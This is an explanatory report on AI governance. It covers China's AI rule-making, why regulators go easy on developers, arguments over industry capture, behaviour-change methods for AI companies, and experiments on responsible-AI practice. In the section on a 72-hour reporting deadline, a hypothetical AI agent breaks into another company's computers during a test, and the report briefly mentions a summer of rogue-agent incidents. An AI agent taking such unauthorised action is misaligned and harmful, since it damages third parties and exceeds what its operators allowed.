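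Rivalry may have encouraged China to act. Tanner and colleagues describe its ambition to build an alternative set of international institutions for AI, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to create one such institution, based in Shanghai. If China wants other countries to follow its rules, it needs to write them first. Chinese leaders also have domestic reasons, including their wish to control what AI systems tell people, and outsiders can see little of how they weigh these reasons. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no such law followed. China's promise to move faster is therefore weak evidence that a strict law is coming soon.

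### Why a regulator may go easy on a company

A government that passes a strict law still needs people who can apply it. New York City's regulator struggled to check even short audits of hiring software. Specialists who can judge a frontier developer's safety tests can usually earn far more at the developer, and those who join the regulator may be hoping to work for the developer later. Some organisations are trying to bring more of this expertise into government. For example, the Center for AI Safety mentions a new fellowship that places technical specialists in American government offices.

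Regulators also have to choose which cases to pursue. Suppose an agency with 20 investigators could complete either 200 cases a year against small employers or one against a frontier developer with excellent lawyers. If legislators judge the agency by how many cases it closes, its managers have a good reason to pursue the small employers. Losing the large case could also set a precedent that weakens the law.

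Fear of blame can discourage regulators from acting. Drug regulators must approve a medicine before companies can sell it, so people can blame them for approving one that kills. Most AI laws let a developer release a model without permission. A regulator that then intervenes can expect complaints from customers and politicians, while one that fails to notice that a developer skipped a test will probably face no criticism unless the model causes a disaster. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has tested it among AI regulators. If it is right, requiring approval before release would probably make officials more cautious, perhaps too cautious about useful products.

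Regulators also need political support. At the signing of the September accord, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law against companies. The June order on frontier models gave the leading roles to the Treasury and security agencies, and only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the order's early access to models will connect with that centre's evaluations. If it doesn't, officials could receive a model early and still learn little about it.

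California may soon provide a better test of a regulator's willingness to act. The Midas Project, a campaign group, has argued that SpaceX's AI division may have broken SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without the transparency reports the law requires. The allegation may be wrong, but the attorney general could check whether the reports are missing without model access or testing expertise. Lack of skill would therefore be a poor explanation if prosecutors ignored a clear breach of this kind.

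Lenient enforcement is sometimes reasonable. A regulator may get a faster correction by calling a company than by suing it, and the research on workplace inspections supports combining advice with penalties. Outsiders can best tell whether a regulator is being patient or weak by looking at what happens to a company that ignores its advice.

### Whether industry has captured AI policy

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry has so much influence over rules, or over the people who enforce them, that the rules or enforcers serve the industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler set out a version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A company may gain millions from a favourable rule that costs each citizen a few cents, so the company will put far more effort into getting the rule than citizens will put into opposing it.

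People who think this has happened in AI can point to changes in companies' positions. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and then abandoned that position, while Washington came to treat rules as an obstacle. The institute campaigns for stricter control of the industry, but the companies' earlier statements are on the record. In December 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor was trying to make the RAISE Act more like California's law, and accused her of gutting the act. The main federal response to a summer of incidents was an accord that let companies police themselves.

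Companies have also lost important fights. They could not stop the June restrictions or the Illinois audit law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules that much of the industry wanted. The ban had seemed likely to pass in some form a day earlier. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how a deal between two Republican senators collapsed within 24 hours. Industry-backed candidates then did badly in the midterms.

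The claim also treats "industry" as a single group, which it is not. Gage reports that by early November 2026, AI-focused super PACs favoring safety and stricter control had spent $44.4 million, while those favoring lighter rules had spent $27.9 million. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Each side accuses the other of capture. Anthropic's critics say strict rules would protect established companies from new competitors, and Leading the Future's critics say weak rules would let developers pass their risks on to everyone else. Lobbying records cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the public interest is. The revenue thresholds in the new state laws somewhat weaken the accusation against Anthropic, since the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers and not on start-ups.

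A company that opposes regulation often needs only to prevent change, which is easier than causing it. Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often failed to get what it wanted, but existing policy usually survived. While there is no federal AI law, a developer that wants none benefits from this tendency. Congress's failure to pass one is therefore consistent with heavy industry influence, but also with ordinary deadlock.

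Companies seem to have the most influence over details of AI policy that few voters follow, such as the wording of a reporting duty, and much less over something as visible as a data centre. This fits the evidence better than the broader claim that industry has captured AI policy as a whole. If Congress writes an AI law in 2027, researchers could test the narrower claim by comparing successive drafts with each company's requests and checking whether companies won more changes in the sections that received the least press coverage.

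## Choosing and testing interventions

Behavioural scientists try to find out what is stopping people from acting before they choose a measure, and then test whether it changed what people do. People who want AI companies to be more careful often start instead with a measure they already favour, such as a fine, a training course or a public pledge. Any of these can fail if it addresses the wrong problem. For example, a fine does little when engineers can't tell that something has gone wrong, and training them won't help much if managers would rather keep an incident quiet.

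### From a goal to a tested measure

The method has five steps:

1. Name who must do what differently. "Be more transparent" is too vague to measure, but "the engineer who finds a serious flaw logs it the same day" is not.
2. Find out what stops them, by watching them work, reading records and interviewing them.
3. Choose a measure that removes that obstacle and that somebody has the power to carry out.
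4. Try it on a small scale, preferably with a comparison group.
5. Measure the behaviour named in the first step, not attendance or opinions.

Designers who think they already know the answer may skip the second step. *Determinants of and interventions for Proton Pump Inhibitor prescription behavior*, a review of why doctors prescribe a common type of stomach drug, warns that the intervention may then not address the real obstacle.

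A survey can also miss an obstacle that everyone shares. Michie and colleagues describe a study of why some family doctors advise smokers to quit more often than others do. The only factor that explained the differences was how much a doctor worried about damaging the relationship with the patient. But doctors were also short of time. If all of them are equally rushed, that can't explain why some give more advice than others, although extra time might help them all. Similarly, a survey that compares AI engineers who run safety tests with those who don't could miss launch deadlines that affect both groups.

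### The Behaviour Change Wheel

Michie and colleagues built a larger framework, the Behaviour Change Wheel, around COM-B. It has nine types of intervention and links each kind of obstacle to the types that might remove it. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Type | What it does | Obstacles it can address | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Increases knowledge or understanding | Capability, motivation | Explain how a model could leak customers' data |
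| Persuasion | Uses communication to stir feelings or prompt action | Motivation | Show executives what an incident cost a competitor |
| Incentivisation | Creates an expectation of reward | Motivation | Count safety work towards promotion |
| Coercion | Creates an expectation of punishment or cost | Motivation | Fine the company for hiding an incident |
| Training | Teaches skills | Capability | Have engineers practise running a safety test |
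| Restriction | Uses rules to limit the opportunity for a behaviour or its competitors | Opportunity | Forbid releases without a signed test report |
| Environmental restructuring | Changes people's physical or social surroundings | Opportunity, motivation | Build the test into the release software |
| Modelling | Gives people an example to imitate | Motivation | Have a respected engineer share their own failed tests |
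| Enablement | Provides means or removes barriers in other ways | Capability, opportunity, motivation | Lend the team a biologist |

The outer ring of the Wheel contains seven kinds of policy that can deliver these interventions: communication campaigns, guidelines, taxes, regulation, legislation, planning and services. One law can deliver several interventions. For instance, California's SB 53 threatens developers with fines, which is coercion, and requires the largest ones to set up an anonymous reporting channel, which is environmental restructuring.

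Seven of the Wheel's nine types of intervention can address motivation, so it narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. There is some evidence that measures designed with the Wheel can work. *General practice chlamydia testing* cites a randomised trial in which an educational programme based on the Wheel increased alcohol screening in primary care, compared with a group on a waiting list. The trial shows that the programme was better than no programme, but to find out whether the Wheel itself helped, researchers would have to compare the programme with one designed without it.

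### Audit trails at mid-size AI companies

In one published worked example of the method, a non-profit wants machine-learning teams at mid-size companies to keep audit trails, which are records that an outsider can later use to check how a team built an AI system. The user research in the example is imaginary, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about real companies.

In the example, the teams know about audit trails from other industries but have never kept one. They release software so quickly that they struggle to maintain even their internal notes. Most use customers' data and worry that detailed records would breach privacy rules. Some like the idea because a reputation for responsibility would help them recruit, while others think small companies already face too many rules.

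The non-profit can't fine anyone, so it can't use coercion. Record-keeping software might fail because the teams have no good documentation habits to support. A prize could reach many companies but might influence only those that expect to win, and it would add motivation when the teams mainly lack time and a safe way to keep records. A short template that leaves out customers' data would address those obstacles better. The non-profit could offer it to 30 of 60 companies, chosen at random, and after six months ask an auditor to judge which of the 60 had usable records.

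### Why a company might miss a 72-hour deadline

As another hypothetical example, suppose that during a test, a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's computers, and the developer reports this 200 hours after the first sign of trouble appeared in its logs. The reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act is 72 hours. At least four obstacles could explain the delay.

| Obstacle | What an investigator would find | A remedy that fits | A remedy that would probably fail |
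|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do not recognise an incident | Engineers saw the alert and filed it as a routine test failure | Training with realistic cases, and a short list of events that always count | A larger fine, because the engineers think there is nothing to report |
| No one owns the report | Several people knew, and each assumed that another team would report it | A named duty officer, with a deputy, who must send the report | More training, because staff had already recognised the incident |
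| Managers fear publicity | A finished draft waited days for approval | A first report that the regulator keeps confidential | A clearer form, because the form was already complete |
| Rivals do not report | Managers say that customers will compare them with rivals who admit nothing | Checks on every developer, with the results published together | Confidential reports alone, because no company could see whether its rivals were reporting |

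The last two obstacles look the same from outside because both lead managers to hold back a finished report. But confidentiality could solve the first and prolong the second. To tell them apart, an investigator could ask managers whether they would report publicly if they were sure their rivals would too. If they say yes, they need that assurance more than confidentiality.

A fine could persuade managers to report an incident despite the bad publicity, but it might have to be very large. Suppose managers expect a public report to cost $40 million in lost business, and expect a 10% chance that someone will discover the incident if they hide it. If discovery would bring the same bad publicity plus a fine, the fine would have to exceed $360 million to make reporting cheaper than hiding. Keeping reports confidential might lower the cost of reporting to $1 million. Hiding the incident would still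 carry an expected loss of $4 million, so managers who considered only money would report it even without a fine.

A company may also face several of these obstacles at once. If the 200 hours consisted of 100 before anyone recognised the incident, 60 before anyone took charge and 40 waiting for approval, cutting approval to five hours would still leave the report 93 hours late. The company should record the three delays separately, because if it measured only whether it met the deadline, it would wrongly conclude that the change had no effect.

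Serious incidents are rare, so the company could test its remedies with unannounced drills. It could stage 20 simulated incidents, use the new procedure for 10 chosen at random, and compare the reporting delays. It should also count false alarms, because staff could meet any deadline by reporting everything.

### What researchers have tried with AI practitioners

Most studies of responsible AI in industry describe obstacles, and few test ways to remove them. Deng and colleagues found that 19 of the 161 papers they reviewed proposed tools or procedures for a particular use or stage of development. They urge researchers to start testing such measures in real workplaces.

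In the largest relevant experiment, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's maths scores from the biographical details in a job application. About 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly divided all the engineers into four groups. One group received representative training data, and the other three received data from an unrepresentative sample. Of those three, one got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short guide to correcting the data.

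Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with better data worked harder and responded more to incentives, which the researchers also randomized. A company with poor data may therefore get less from paying a bonus for fairer models. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group that received it wrote worse programs than the group that got only the reminder.

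Cowgill and colleagues tested the engineers' programs by running them on 20,000 people's details. This is much better than asking engineers what they would do. But nobody planned to use the programs, so the engineers faced no pressure from a product manager to launch them.

A smaller experiment tested DocML, a tool that displays the headings of a model card (a short public description of an AI model) beside the programmer's code and points out empty sections. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that three of the eight people who used DocML wrote about ethics, compared with none of the eight who worked without it. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, chance would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of those three people got the tool only near the end. DocML did not help people correct errors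 the researchers had planted in the documentation, since most people in both groups fixed one of the three planted errors.

The session lasted about an hour, and the researchers had reminded everyone about model cards beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether the tool would work as a nudge in an ordinary job. The same paper also sampled descriptions written outside the experiment. Hugging Face labels the description files on its site as model cards and provides instructions, but the sampled files contained about as much information as descriptions elsewhere that did not mention model cards, so telling developers what good documentation looks like was apparently not enough to improve it.

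Some developers think responsible AI (RAI) has nothing to do with them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to reach them with "sticky stories", surprising and severe accounts of harm that a language model writes about the developer's own product. In one, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

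Twenty-nine practitioners each looked for possible harms from their own project, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length.

| Average per person | No stories, then ordinary stories | No stories, then sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent looking for harms | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
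| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The researchers assigned the type of story at random, so this is good evidence that sticky stories held people's attention and broadened their thinking during the session. One participant first said that bias had nothing to do with software that writes code, but later agreed that such software could work worse for code written in languages other than English.

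There is much less evidence that the stories changed anyone's work. The researchers emailed 25 participants after two months, and nine replied. The six repliers who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter data checks. Nobody verified these changes, and people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply. Dramatic stories could also lead a team to spend its time on an unlikely harm because it is vivid.

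Other studies measure feelings or intentions. *The Role of Process and Outcome Accountability Claims* (Schmidt, Bartsch and Adam, 2023) describes an online experiment with 164 AI developers. Telling developers they were accountable for how they worked made them feel more accountable than telling them they were accountable for results, but the difference disappeared when the message included supporting data. *How AI Developers’ Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions* (Bartsch and Schmidt, 2023) describes a survey of 132 developers about imagined projects. Those who felt accountable tended to choose systems that were less autonomous and easier to understand, but also more able to keep learning after release. The last choice is not obviously safer, since a system that keeps learning can change after testing.

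Feeling responsible for a problem doesn't determine who is accountable for it. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020) studied developer teams that had to use a formal method for thinking through ethical decisions. The teams reflected more on their responsibility, but some still said they could not be held accountable because they were only building prototypes.

Rewards are even less well tested. In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) predict that rewards would make developers more willing to document and explain their decisions, and that sanctions would make them less willing. They planned to test these predictions with imagined scenarios but had no results to report.

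Software security is a useful comparison because developers there also have to spend time preventing harm that may never happen. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, used COM-B to interview 28 software practitioners and identified 33 drivers of secure programming, including tools that fit into developers' existing work and support from managers. The list could help a company diagnose its own obstacles, but the researchers did not test any remedies. In a 2019 experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues hired 43 freelancers to write a website's registration system, paid them either €100 or €200, and told only some of them to store passwords securely. The explicit request improved security, while the higher pay made no significant difference. Before offering bonuses, a company could try writing safety requirements into each task, which costs little.

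### Testing inspections, start dates and legal thresholds

Governments can test larger measures if they plan a comparison before a rule takes effect. Suppose a city has 200 employers that use hiring software, and enough inspectors to visit 100 of them. If the city chooses the 100 at random, researchers can later check all 200 in the same way to see which have had a proper audit. If 50% of the inspected employers and 30% of the others have had one, the estimated effect of inspection is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33.

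Recorded violations would be a misleading outcome measure, because inspectors find violations in the places they visit. Comparing inspected employers with uninspected ones could also understate the effect of inspections if the uninspected employers hear about the visits and improve too.

When a rule must eventually apply to everyone, a government can test it by staggering the start dates. For example, it could randomly divide employers into two groups and start with one. Suppose the share with a proper audit rises from 20% to 50% in the first group and from 20% to 35% in the group still waiting, perhaps because a scandal worried employers in both. The rule's estimated effect is then 15 percentage points, rather than the full 30-point rise in the first group. If employers in the second group start preparing early, the true effect is larger than this estimate.

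The one-year gap between California's law on frontier developers and those in New York and Illinois is a poor substitute for a planned delay because the laws cover mostly the same companies. A developer that had to comply with California's law in 2026 could not serve as a comparison company that wasn't subject to such a law.

Researchers can also compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. New York's law applies above $500 million in annual revenue, and a company with $510 million probably resembles one with $490 million in most other ways. If the two groups behave very differently, the law is a likely reason. But companies may deliberately stay below the threshold, which would make the comparison less reliable. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen showed in 2016 that France has unusually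 many firms just below that size. Researchers would also learn little about companies far above the threshold, such as OpenAI. The method would work much better for a rule that covered thousands of deployers than for one that covered a few developers.

### What to do when there are only a few companies

Even a perfectly run experiment on frontier developers would produce weak statistical evidence, because there are so few of them. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for a new kind of inspection, there would be 20 possible choices. If all three inspected developers improved more than the other three, the probability of that happening by luck would be one in 20, which only just meets the usual standard of evidence. If one uninspected developer improved more than one of the inspected ones, the probability of a result at least that strong by luck would be at least one in ten.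 With only four developers, two of them inspected, even a perfect result would happen by luck one time in six.

The companies also influence each other. If an inspection leads one developer to adopt a better test and its rivals copy the test within a month, the difference between the groups disappears, even though the inspection worked. A shock such as the summer's rogue-agent incidents can change how all six companies behave at once.

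Collecting more data from each company doesn't solve this problem. Zhu's 710 safety commitments, for instance, are not independent pieces of evidence, because they came from only seven companies and one executive's decision can change dozens of them in a single revision.

Researchers can learn more from experiments inside a company. A developer could randomly assign 300 safety alerts to go either to a named duty officer or through its usual channel, then compare response times. This could produce a precise answer for that company, though a company with different managers might get a different answer. The developer would also have to let outsiders see the results, including disappointing ones.

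When a measure applies to a whole company, dated records can be more informative than a comparison of averages. For example, the match between SB 53's wording and Anthropic's compliance framework is persuasive even though it comes from one company. Researchers can strengthen such evidence by writing down beforehand what they expect to find if the law matters and what they expect if it does not.

### When incentives backfire

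People who are rewarded for a number may improve the number without improving anything else. A company that pays engineers for each incident report may get five reports about one incident. If it rewards teams for having few incidents, they may stop reporting them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job can also draw effort away from the rest. An engineer with a bonus for reporting quickly has less reason to spend a week finding the cause. If a legal deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident has occurred, the company can delay that decision and still meet the deadline.

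An incentive can also weaken a sense of duty, which psychologists and economists call crowding out. In an experiment published by Gneezy and Rustichini in 2000, six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Executives at a company with billions in revenue could similarly see a $1 million fine as the price of breaking a rule. But the experiment studied parents, and the research on workplace inspections suggests that penalties often make companies safer.

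Crowding out is also a problem for the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, who suggest bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that praise tended to increase people's interest in an activity, while expected rewards such as money tended to reduce it. Bounties could therefore produce more reports while the money lasts, but leave developers less willing to report flaws without payment.

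Warnings can backfire too. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) asked about 500 people with management experience to decide whether imaginary companies should use AI for hiring and lending. Those who read an article arguing that AI bias is inescapable recommended AI 0.28 standard deviations less strongly than those who read no article, even though the AI systems in the examples produced smaller gaps between groups than the human decisions they would replace. An article that compared AI with human decisions made people more favourable to AI. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that campaigners should say what they want a company to do instead.

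Weak rules could also reduce companies' voluntary efforts. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* describes a game-theory model in which companies respond to poorly targeted rules by investing less in safety and leaving the work to others. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $6 million on making a model safe and a deployer spends $1 million. If a new rule makes the deployer spend $3 million, the developer might cut its spending to $3 million, and the total would fall from $7 million to $6 million. The game-theory model can't show how often companies respond this way. A regulator could check by tracking what both companies spend, although spending is only a rough guide to safety.

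A pilot is more likely to reveal that an incentive has backfired if it measures something the incentive does not reward and continues after the incentive ends. For example, a developer that pays staff for incident reports could occasionally stage a harmless incident without telling them. If staff report fewer of these after the payments stop than they did before the payments began, the scheme has probably made them less willing to report incidents without pay.
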